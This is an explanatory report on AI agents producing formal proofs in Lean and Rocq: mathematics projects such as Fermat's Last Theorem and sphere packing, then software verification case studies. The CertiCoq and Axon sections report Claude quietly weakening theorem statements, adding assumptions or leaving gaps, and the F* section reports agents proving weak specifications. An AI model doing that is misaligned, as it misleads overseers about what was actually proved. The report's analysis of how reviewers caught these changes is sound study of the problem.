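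The comparison between three weeks and 18 months is therefore misleading. Jason Rute, replying to Poiroux, added that the earlier participants weren't Lean experts and were partly there to learn. He also said that specialists had probably formalized the ordinary theorem faster in other proof assistants. Rushing to finish a proof also skips the work of making the code clean enough for other people to build on. Rute worried that the company had in some ways "scooped" a project whose purpose was learning.

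The theorem suited Gauss because it needed few new definitions. Rute counted about 30, all basic. He expected Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs a great many, to be a very different kind of project, and he did not think Gauss's approach would extend to it.

### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

The Kepler conjecture is the three-dimensional case of the sphere packing problem. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions the best arrangement places the balls on a lattice called E8 and fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Her proof uses a theorem that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It applies to any smooth, rapidly decaying function *f* that is not zero everywhere. If *f*(*x*) ≤ 0 whenever |*x*| ≥ 1, and the Fourier transform *f̂* is never negative, then no packing can have a density above *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) times the volume of a ball of radius 1/2. Viazovska found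 a "magic" function for which this bound equals the density of the E8 packing, so no packing can be denser.

She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began formalizing the proof in March 2024. Their team wrote a blueprint, the main definitions and the statement of the theorem, and later opened the project to volunteers. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the judgement this took. Viazovska's function is a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper the choice of path makes no difference, so her article doesn't specify one, but a Lean definition must. Mathlib could justify changing the path only when the shapes involved were rectangles, so the team built its definition from horizontal and vertical segments. The team also developed much of the theory of modular forms that the proof needs, and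 wrote two new tactics for routine calculations.

By early 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean. One important gap was the proof that the two functions that make up the magic function, *a* and *b*, satisfy *â* = *a* and *b̂* = −*b*. The usual argument moves a path that touches the real line, where the integrands are undefined. In five days in February, Gauss proved these identities and everything else that was missing, working from the blueprint and the existing code. It also proved a general result about modular forms that was mentioned in the blueprint but not needed for the main theorem. The code grew to 80,000 lines, and a later cleanup reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues report that this cleanup was harder than generating the proof.

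Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* reports that the team had expected to need another six months with existing tools. If that estimate was right, Gauss saved a lot of time, but at the end of a project that had already run for almost two years.

### The dispute over credit

Math, Inc. began working with the team in November 2025, when an earlier version of Gauss proved several smaller facts for the project. The company then stopped communicating, and Hariharan told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*) that his team did not know whether it was still working on the proof. The team had planned to give part of the remaining work to an undergraduate as a thesis.

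Poiroux said Math, Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. In Poiroux's account, the company later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised to get a complete result. The company's announcement differs slightly, since it describes finishing the project as a goal the company had set itself after the November collaboration.

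Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, recalls Hariharan coming to his office looking pale after hearing the news. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) calls what happened a "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrows from the mathematician Matt Ballard. Avigad thought it would be unfair to advertise the result purely as a success for AI, since most of the people who had planned and prepared it were early in their careers.

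He was more worried that the company would declare the project done. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team had wanted to understand her argument better and to build a library for later work. Once a company had taken credit for finishing, nobody would have much incentive to turn long, narrowly focused code into that library.

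Senior members of the Lean community, including the maintainers, helped the team respond. Math, Inc. agreed to give the team appropriate credit and to work openly with it to improve the code. In its announcement, the company says it "helped" to verify the result. Poiroux admitted that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences, and he became a co-author of the team's paper in April 2026. The agreement settled credit, but Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely Gauss's code follows the proof they had planned, and they expected to replace parts of the code.

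### Sphere packing in 24 dimensions

Within days of Viazovska's 2016 proof, she and four colleagues used similar techniques to solve the problem in 24 dimensions. No team had prepared a blueprint for this case. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the published paper, and that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. According to Math, Inc., this took two weeks, and Gauss searched the literature by itself when the proof required other results. The two cases together came to about 200,000 lines, after Gauss cut its code from a peak of 500,000.

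This is much better evidence than the 8-dimensional case that an AI system can plan a long formal proof. But as Avigad points out, the 24-dimensional result builds on the 8-dimensional one, and by the time Gauss started, Lean had definitions of packings and their density and a good part of the theory of modular forms, much of it from Hariharan's team.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive integers when *n* > 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after repairing a gap with Richard Taylor. The proof is by contradiction. Any solution would define an elliptic curve called the Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that this curve would correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a much simpler modular form, of weight 2 and level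 2, would also exist. No such form exists, so there is no solution.

Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London has funding from 2024 to 2029 to work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In that period it aims to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, using a more modern argument than Wiles's. In the 2025 discussion about Gauss, Rute asked Buzzard whether he would be happy or sad if Math, Inc. finished the proof first, and Buzzard replied that he would be "elated".

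Anthropic finished first. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote a complete proof, which the company announced on 4 September. The proof has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

The first attempts failed after some early progress, when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Code from these attempts still made up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The run succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, an open platform for large formalizations. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, names Prove2Me's builders as Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Peng, an Anthropic researcher, also started the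 Fermat attempt.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its platform divides up the work. The platform stores every theorem separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent can submit a proof or disproof of a statement. The proof may rely on other statements on the platform, including unproved ones. Once those are proved, the platform automatically marks the original theorem as proved.

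The Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019, concerns the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube. If you choose more than half of them, at least one chosen corner must have √*n* or more chosen neighbours. An agent derived this from a few lemmas about matrices, and each lemma then became a separate problem that another agent could work on without downloading the rest of the proof. One agent relied on a lemma that a second agent showed to be false. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

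For Fermat, this structure gave the agents a shared record of the remaining work, which they had previously lacked. Each theorem also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse. Anthropic credits the platform with the success, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. However, Anthropic did not publish a controlled comparison, and Chen and colleagues caution that their own case studies cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

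### What people contributed to the Fermat proof

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean or mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A human reviewer also remarked on which of Mazur's arguments Claude had followed, but only after the agents had finished that part of the proof.

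The agents took over planning and most of the statement checking. Other agents usually examined a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case only in general terms. Another agent worked through the case and found a counterexample before any proof used the lemma. The agents often greatly underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

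On an ordinary Prove2Me project, a person has to confirm the main statement, its definitions and the most important lemmas one by one. To help people who cannot read Lean, an agent that has not seen the source translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, which they can compare with the source. Fermat's theorem needed much less of this checking because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. An odd definition of a modular form in the middle of the proof might make a lemma less useful to other people, but it could not change the meaning of the final theorem. After the run, the team rebuilt the proof outside the platform and checked it with two independent programs.

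*The Next Web* describes the human input as two sentences. That is roughly right for the mathematical guidance during those 11 days, but it leaves out the people who built Prove2Me and the software around the agents, and the people whose mathematics Claude used. Claude followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, who had collected and simplified Wiles's argument. It also adapted 106 files, with credit, from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of a special case. They are a tiny fraction of the proof's roughly 60,000 files, but some of the adapted work belongs to the central part of the argument.

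Buzzard congratulated Anthropic in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, and there was no public quarrel like the one over sphere packing. The Next Web reports that he also inspected the code for signs of cheating, found none, and judged that the proof "adds nothing" mathematically. He still intends to contribute general number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Claude's code does neither, and Mathlib would not accept it in its present form.

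Buzzard received £1 million for five years. Claude produced about six billion output tokens, which *The Next Web* prices at $300,000 using the public rate for a similar model. The difference in cost is less striking because the $300,000 covers only one finished proof, while the grant is meant to pay for a library and an explanation as well.

People can do smaller projects without a grant or a company's computers. In three days, three Anthropic researchers used personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. On Prove2Me, six agents using two subscriptions took 13 days to formalize material from a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in machine learning, and produced 151,000 lines.

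### Prime gaps and a 150-page plan

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. James Maynard brought this down to 600 with a different method, and the online collaboration Polymath8b improved the bound to 246. Axiom, another AI company, formalized the bounds of 600 and 246 in 2026. (It is no longer the record. Charton, Hong and colleagues, in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, have since reached 212.)

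*Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, describes three stages. The team wrote a blueprint, the company's system AxiomProver produced the Lean proofs, and people then reviewed the code and organized it into a library with the help of in-house tools. The paper lists 42 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, but gives no duration or line count.

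Seven mathematicians, Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, wrote the blueprint of about 150 pages in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. Two of them, Hariharan and Bhavik Mehta, were also on the sphere packing team. The argument starts with 50 fixed whole numbers *h*₁, …, *h*₅₀, the largest of which is 246 more than the smallest. For each *n* between *N* and 2*N*, one less than the number of primes among *n* + *h*₁, …, *n* + *h*₅₀ is multiplied by a nonnegative weight *w*ₙ. If these products have a positive sum, at least one *n* has two or more primes in its list, and those primes differ by at most 246. If this happens for every large *N*, there are infinitely many such pairs.

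The difficulty is choosing the weights. The blueprint reduces this to showing that a certain ratio can be slightly greater than 4, and an exact calculation gives a value above 4.0043. Morrison writes in *Bounded gaps between primes* that Mathlib did not contain the method for constructing such weights, so the project had to develop it.

The mathematicians wrote for a machine rather than for other mathematicians. Each definition introduces exactly one object. Each lemma has one conclusion and the fewest possible assumptions, and lists every earlier entry it uses. A standard identity that a research paper would quote without comment gets its own entry and a full proof. This detail left AxiomProver with much less planning to do.

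The result is also conditional, because it assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which states that primes are, on average, spread very evenly among arithmetic progressions. Mathematicians proved that theorem long ago, but the project did not formalize it. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

### Is the human share shrinking?

The table shows who did each of the seven tasks. For these projects, writing the specification means stating the main theorem.

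| Task | Strong Prime Number Theorem | Packing, 8 dimensions | Packing, 24 dimensions | Fermat | Prime gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing specifications | Adapted from the earlier project | People | Not stated | People, in one line | People, in prose |
| Choosing definitions | Mostly in Mathlib already | People, with small additions by Gauss | Gauss, building on dimension 8 | Claude, building on Mathlib and adapted files | People, in prose |
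| Planning proofs | People, often lemma by lemma | People, with details from Gauss | Gauss, from the paper | Claude, from published proofs | People |
| Finding lemmas | Mostly Gauss | People, then Gauss | Gauss | Claude | People in the blueprint, then AxiomProver |
| Writing tactics | Mostly Gauss | People, then Gauss | Gauss | Claude | AxiomProver |
| Maintaining proofs | Gauss, for the adapted files | Gauss, then people | Gauss shortened its code | Not stated | People, with in-house tools |
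| Auditing | People, for key statements | People | Not stated | Claude for lemmas, people for the final checks | People |

In every case, the AI did most of the work of finding lemmas and writing tactics, which probably took most of the time in older projects. The amount of planning left to people changed the most. In September 2025, mathematicians were breaking up individual steps for Gauss. Five months later, Gauss could work from a research paper, and by August 2026 Claude could work from a large body of literature with occasional advice on priorities.

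The prime gap project doesn't fit this trend, since seven mathematicians wrote a very detailed plan for it in 2026. That may have been a deliberate choice, because Axiom wanted an organized library that people could read alongside the blueprint, and a human plan makes this easier. The sphere packing team wanted something similar and was unhappy when Gauss took a shorter route. So the amount of human work seems to depend on a project's purpose as well as the AI's ability. None of the companies recorded how many hours people spent, so a more exact comparison is impossible.

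All four projects also followed proofs that people had already found, published and checked. This removed the hardest part of planning, which for the Kepler conjecture had included finding a better proof while the formalization was under way. When Gauss or Claude got stuck, a correct argument existed and it could usually look up the details. Mathlib, which more than 600 people have contributed to since 2017, supplied another large part of the foundations. AI has reduced the extra work needed to turn a known proof into a formal one. The Fermat run gives little indication of how much help Claude would need with a theorem that nobody had proved.

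Anthropic reports that Claude formalized many of its own recent results while still proving them, and that it appears to use the partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. In these cases Claude has no finished human proof to copy, and formalization is part of how it finds a proof.

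## Who does what when engineers and AI agents verify software together?

Software verification rarely starts with a goal stated as clearly as Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone has to decide what a compiler or a memory manager must guarantee, and there is usually no published proof for an AI to follow. In 2026 several verification researchers published detailed accounts of verifying software with coding agents. The agents wrote nearly all the new proofs. The accounts differ more in who stated the theorem, who found the invariants, and how people noticed mistakes.

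### Adapting an existing proof

CertiCoq is a compiler that translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its stages translates programs into administrative normal form (ANF), which names every intermediate result, so that `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in let r = f y in r`. CertiCoq can instead use a translation into continuation-passing style (CPS), and in 2021 Zoe Paraskevopoulou and Anvay Grover published a proof that the CPS translation is correct. The proof took experts several months and required a new technique. Paraskevopoulou had also tried to prove the ANF translation correct, but gave up because the proof was too complex for the time she had.

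Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes using Claude Code to write a compiler proof. She first asked it to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, but it kept repeating itself without making progress. It did much better when she had it start over and follow the CPS proof. In about 96 hours it produced 7,783 lines of Rocq, compared with 5,294 for the CPS proof.

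Claude drafted the theorem statements as well as the proofs. Its first version of the main theorem did not allow for arbitrary code after the translated fragment, so it could not be used to reason about larger programs built from such fragments. Claude corrected this after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. It then sketched the proof's thirteen cases, leaving placeholders in the difficult ones, and she decided which to work on next.

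In a few cases she also supplied the mathematical idea in ordinary language. One lemma involved a list of variables in which the same variable could appear twice. She suggested proving that the corresponding values must then be equal, and asked Claude to check whether the approach was feasible before implementing it. Most of her 114 prompts needed less thought, and sent Claude to the next lemma or told it to carry on. Claude sometimes worked for hours without a new prompt. The only proof code she wrote herself was a correction to two tactics, near the end of a file that Claude had copied from the CPS proof and was repairing one error at a time.

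### How Claude weakened a theorem

The most worrying problem was that Claude changed a theorem without reporting it. If a program is supposed to run forever, as a server is, its compiled version should too. The CPS proof handles this with fuel, a number that limits how many steps an evaluation may take. It shows that if the source program runs out of fuel after starting with *f* units, the compiled program runs out after starting with *f*′ units, for some *f*′ ≥ *f*. A program that never stops runs out however large *f* is, so its compiled version also runs out with arbitrarily large amounts of fuel and therefore never stops either.

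This argument doesn't work for ANF, because the translation can reduce the number of steps a program takes. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language, one for the application and two for looking up the variables. The translated program takes only two. With two units of fuel, the source program runs out and the translated program finishes, so no suitable *f*′ exists.

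Claude removed the condition *f*′ ≥ *f* from the statement and used *f*′ = 0 in the proof. Any program runs out of fuel if it starts with none, so this part of the theorem was now true but worthless, and Rocq accepted it. The change was discovered during work on the top-level theorem, presumably because that proof needed the missing condition. If nothing else had depended on the condition, someone would have had to reread the statement to notice the change.

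Claude then explained the obstacle and produced a counterexample, but it could not repair the proof. The theorem in the report covers only programs that terminate. Paraskevopoulova reports in a later essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), that she has since used AI to prove the missing property and found GPT-5.4 with Codex considerably more effective for that task.

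### Replacing an invariant that had become false

In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), Shengyi Wang describes using Codex to repair a proof for CertiGC, a garbage collector written in C and verified in Rocq. The proof's central assumption was no longer true, but the structure of the proof for continuation-passing style (CPS) still worked for A-normal form (ANF).

A garbage collector frees memory that a program can no longer reach. Most objects become useless soon after the program creates them, so CertiGC sorts objects into generations by age, with the youngest in generation 0. To collect generation 0, it starts from the roots, which are the pointers the program is using directly. It copies every generation 0 object they lead to into generation 1, then follows the pointers inside the copies in the same way. Anything it doesn't copy from generation 0 is garbage. The collector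 saves time by not searching the older generations.

This is safe only if no older object points to a younger one. In the original version, a program couldn't change an object's pointers after creating it, so an object could point only to objects that already existed. The proof relied on this invariant, called `no_backward_edge`.

The new version allows programs to update objects. Suppose that *x* is in generation 2 and the program changes its field *k* to point to *y*, in generation 0. If nothing else points to *y*, the collector never finds it, and frees its memory while *x* still points there. To prevent this, a piece of code called a write barrier records the location (*x*, *k*) in a list for generation 0, known as its remembered set. The collector then treats recorded locations as additional roots.

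So the old invariant was false. Wang could have kept it as an assumption, which would have made the proof easier, but the theorem would then have excluded the very programs that the new version was for. During the repair, Codex suggested allowing backward edges as long as the collector had a record of them, and it later wrote the definition in Rocq. If gen(*a*) is the generation of object *a*, and *R*ᵢ is the remembered set for generation *i*, the new invariant is that for every pointer from a field of *a* to an object *b*:

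gen(*a*) > gen(*b*) ⟹ the location of that field is in *R*₍gen(*b*)₎

Wang had to judge whether this condition was the right one, not just whether it made the proof succeed. That required knowing how the collector and the write barrier work and what theorem the collector's users need. The new condition permits every old-to-young pointer that the write barrier records, so it fits programs that update their objects.

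The invariant also has to hold after each collection. In the example, *y* moves to generation 1, which is still younger than *x*'s generation, so the pointer now needs an entry in generation 1's remembered set. The collector can empty generation 0's set because no live objects remain there. Codex formulated the lemma that covers the general case. It also did much of the tedious work of proving that each smaller operation on the heap, the area of memory that holds the objects, preserves the invariant.

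Wang allowed Codex to add or change lemmas, but it had to discuss any new or changed definition, and it could not add preconditions to a C function's specification without evidence that the function needed them. The main theorem's conclusion is still that the objects reachable from the program's ordinary roots form the same graph after a collection, although their addresses may change.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026, a week after Codex started. The verification has two halves. One proves that the C code follows an abstract description of the collector if the preconditions in the code's specification hold. The other proves that this abstract collector preserves the graph, under assumptions of its own. On 1 May, Wang checked whether the preconditions guaranteed those assumptions, and found that the assumptions still included the old `no_backward_edge` condition. The condition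 also appeared in the loop invariant and in every collection step, so the proof about the C code still excluded programs with old-to-young pointers.

This condition came from the original proof, where it had been correct, and not from Codex. Both halves were valid proofs, so Rocq accepted them, and only a comparison of their assumptions exposed the mismatch. Wang and Codex replaced the condition with the new invariant and spent two more days cleaning up the proof. Of Wang's 415 prompts, 134 came after the day Rocq accepted the theorem.

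### Proving rules while still designing them

Move is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects programs that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents new rules for this checker and a Lean proof that they are safe. Ilya Sergey, a co-author, produced the 39,000 lines of Lean with Claude Code in about a month.

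People designed the rules. Claude wrote the Lean model of how programs run, the safety theorem and its proof, and Sergey reviewed them. The proof shows that each step of an accepted program leads from one valid state to another, and most of the work was finding a strong enough definition of "valid". The final definition has 35 conditions, most of which Claude suggested. Whenever a case of the proof failed, Claude proposed another condition, and Sergey kept, reworded or rejected it.

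Claude did less well when a proof needed a new idea. For example, one proof had to show that writing a new value through a reference doesn't invalidate other references. Claude tried to prove that all references in use at the same time are connected, which is false because a program can create two independently. The correct argument uses the fact that the old and new values have the same type, so every path to a field inside the old value still exists in the new one.

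That argument fails for types whose values come in several variants, because the available fields change when a variant with fields *x* and *y* replaces one that has only *x*, or the reverse. Claude suggested an encoding that did not solve this problem. Sergey chose one in which every value stores the fields of all the variants, with default values in the unused ones, so the set of fields never changes.

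Failed proofs also exposed three mistakes in the rules. Two were misordered arguments in the Lean version. The third was in the design itself. When a function returned, the checker examined every reference it had tracked instead of only those still in use, so it could reject valid programs. The Move team confirmed the problem and fixed it.

Since Claude had written most of the definitions, Sergey also tested them. A version of the checker that runs in Lean gave the expected answers on 156 programs from the Move compiler's tests. The safety theorem has 23 preconditions and would be worthless if no program could satisfy them all, so Lean confirmed that 31 test programs do.

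In *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, a talk about the project, Sergey estimates that human steering made up about 30% of the effort. In his timeline, exploratory work began in May 2024 and people's design discussions turned into rules in December 2025. The month covers only the main push.

### Letting agents write the specifications too

Researchers at Microsoft also had agents write the first draft of the specifications. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) used agents with F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. The agents built verified data structures, translated unverified code while inferring its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. Human experts described the problems in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications, and occasionally supplied a key invariant. The researchers estimate that three experts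 did in two weeks what would have taken roughly half a year by hand. If that means half a person-year, the agents reduced the human labour to about a quarter.

A related project shows how much work reviewing can be. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a standard algorithms textbook and a one-line request to implement and verify a selection from it. About a month later, the agents had written more than 100,000 lines covering around 50 algorithms and data structures, with none written by Swamy himself. Roughly 5,000 of those lines were specifications for people to check.

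One of the algorithms was Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network. The specification should require the program's answer for every point to equal the true shortest distance. The agents needed about a dozen rounds of comments from Swamy to write this specification.

| Version | What the agents proved | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| First | *d*(start) ≤ 0 | Says nothing about any other point |
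| Intermediate | If an extra check at the end succeeds, the distances are consistent with each other | The check isn't part of the algorithm, and nothing guarantees that it succeeds |
| Later | *d*(*v*) ≤ *δ*(*v*) for every *v* | A program that always answers 0 satisfies it |
| Final | *d*(*v*) = *δ*(*v*) for every *v*, where *δ*(*v*) is the length of a real path and no path is shorter | Only minor untidiness |

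Swamy had other agents review the specifications several times, but they all missed the extra check, which he noticed himself. He now thinks it might have been better to settle the specifications before letting the agents write code and proofs.

Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, delegated even more. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote in 34 days. Claude also wrote the definition of the programming language, the model of the processor and all the proofs. Rinard planned the steps with Claude and redirected it when it got stuck, but did not read the verified code.

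Claude spent most of its time searching for proofs. When one was difficult, it sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left a `sorry` and explained why that was acceptable. Paraskevopoulou had a similar experience, but agents don't always take these shortcuts. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company's account of verifying the mathematics in one of its own papers, reports no such shortcuts. When a mistake in the definitions made one theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version from the paper anyway.

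Sometimes Claude was stuck because the theorem was false, or much harder than it needed to be, and the best solution was to change the compiler. In one case, Rinard had the compiler keep explicit type information for its temporary variables, which made the properties easy to prove. For optimizations, he used Leroy's approach to register allocation in CompCert, where a verified checker checks the output of an unverified program. If the checker rejects an optimization, the compiler discards it. Claude could therefore change the compiler's register allocation in minutes, without updating a proof.

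Testing also found a bug that the proofs could easily have missed. The compiler stored values in x18, a register that macOS reserves on ARM processors. This restriction comes from the operating system, so it had no obvious place in the processor model, which described the hardware. The bug showed up when a test program compiled with Axon gave a different result from its reference version.

### Using specifications that already exist

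Some programs have an obvious property to prove. In the lean-zip project, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. According to de Moura, Claude needed little guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. That theorem is easy to understand, but a program that just copied its input would also satisfy it, so the tests still mattered.

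Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, proved a single property for many programs. They started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source libraries. Fuzzing runs a library on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point that passes the input to the library. Fuzzing can show only that the inputs it tried are safe.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026), a paper about a browser-based tool for proof assistants, gives the total as 239 entry points and reports that Rocq checked all the proofs.

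Claude's no-crash proofs guarantee that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It does not cover library code that the chosen entry points never reach, or rule out wrong answers from programs that exit normally. It also doesn't carry over automatically to other processors, because a compiler produces different machine code for them. Nagashima notes that Anthropic lists the adequacy of its specifications and machine models as a limitation.

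Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody could review that much proof line by line, but proving the same property for every program leaves people far less to review. Theorem used a similar idea in an earlier project that translated Rocq code into Lean. *lf-lean* explains that people defined once how to generate the specification for each translation, and models then did the individual tasks. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. This works for properties that many programs share, but correct output means something different for a compression library than for a garbage collector.

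### Which divisions of labour recur

| Project | Main theorem | Invariants and proof ideas | Proof | How mistakes came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiCoq | Claude, following a human proof | Earlier human proof, with help from Paraskevopoulou on hard cases | Claude, except for two tactics | Later proofs and Paraskevopoulou's review |
| CertiGC | Conclusion from the earlier proof, with new assumptions that Wang reviewed | Codex proposed the new invariant and Wang accepted it | People for the groundwork, mostly Codex for the repair | Wang's audit of the assumptions |
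| Move | Claude, with Sergey's review | Mostly Claude for the invariant, Sergey for the hardest ideas | Claude | Failed proofs |
| F* algorithms | Agents, revised after Swamy's comments | Agents | Agents | Swamy's reading of the specifications |
| Axon | Claude, under Rinard's supervision | Claude, with redirection from Rinard | Claude | Tests, failed proofs and the optimization checker |

Agents had already taken over tactic writing in mathematics, so it isn't surprising that they did the same in software verification. Their part in finding invariants is a bigger change, because establishing invariants took up most of the proof effort on seL4. But Wang and Sergey still had to choose among the suggestions, which they could do because they understood what the programs were for. *Agentic Proof Automation* (Xu and Odersky, 2026) describes an even more traditional arrangement, in which people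 supply the definitions, theorems and proof strategies and agents do most of the remaining work.

People also tried to stop agents from changing what they had to prove. Wang restricted changes to definitions. A stricter option is to freeze the specifications, as in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), where an agent had to prove a library correct without hints, under the same fixed specifications as an existing human proof. It succeeded with 27,993 lines of proof, compared with 33,502 for the human version, by using more but smaller lemmas and relying more on an automatic solver. Freezing a specification helps only if it is already right, and Swamy's first specification for Dijkstra's algorithm was not.

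These accounts are a poor basis for estimating how much time other people would save. Most of the authors were experts, and some were extending their own work. Paraskevopoulou had co-written the proof that Claude used as a template, and Wang was the first author of the 2019 paper on the framework behind CertiGC. Paraskevopoulou says her success depended partly on having a close template and an expert who could give targeted guidance. Her comparison of four days with several months also favours the AI, because the months spent on the earlier proof included inventing the technique.

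Few of the researchers recorded their own hours. Paraskevopoulou supervised Claude while doing other work and kept no detailed log. She and Wang report "active hours", calculated from the agents' logs by leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes, but these mainly measure how long the agents were running. Paraskevopoulou gave 114 prompts in 62.6 active hours, about two an hour, and Wang gave 415 in 59.3, about seven an hour. Replacing an invariant may need closer supervision than adapting a proof, but the two researchers also used different agents and had different working habits.

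## How can a checked proof establish the wrong thing, and how is that noticed?

Rocq accepted the CertiCoq theorem after Claude weakened it, and it accepted the CertiGC proof with an outdated assumption still in place. Rocq's kernel was correct in both cases, because both proofs established their formal statements. An auditor has to look for problems that a kernel can't detect, and occasionally for mistakes in the kernel itself.

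### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of natural numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. This Lean function ignores its input and always returns the empty list:

```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
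```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element is larger than a later one. An empty list has no elements to break this rule, so one library lemma proves the theorem.

The specification also has to connect the output to the input. Requiring both lists to contain the same numbers rules out `emptySort`, but a function could still drop or add duplicates. The condition that works compares counts. Every number must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input, or in Lean, `∀ a, (sort xs).count a = xs.count a`. For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, the three specifications give these results:

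| Output | In order | In order, same numbers | In order, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| `[1, 3]` | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| `[1, 1, 3]` | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| `[3, 1, 3]` | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| `[1, 3, 3]` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The last specification allows exactly one output for each list of numbers, but a list of customers sorted by age could have more than one, because two customers of the same age could come in either order. If that order matters, the specification needs another condition.

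### Assumptions and definitions

A theorem can also be worthless because nothing satisfies its assumptions, like the earlier claim about prime numbers equal to 4. That example was made up for the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, which also describes a real project that may have this problem. The project concerns the operation exp(*x*) − log(*y*), which together with the number 1 generates all the usual functions on a scientific calculator. Some of the project's corollaries assume a condition called `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`, but the project gives no example that satisfies it. The corollaries follow from the assumption, but they may not apply to anything.

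Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot if they come before the theorem, where Lean lets authors declare variables and hypotheses for later use. Jason Rute mentioned this trick in a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive and said such problems had been rare so far.

A theorem can look familiar but mislead because of the definitions behind it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes Lean interpret `+` on natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The file compiles, the axiom list looks normal, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. The proof is valid because the statement actually means 1 × 0 = 0.

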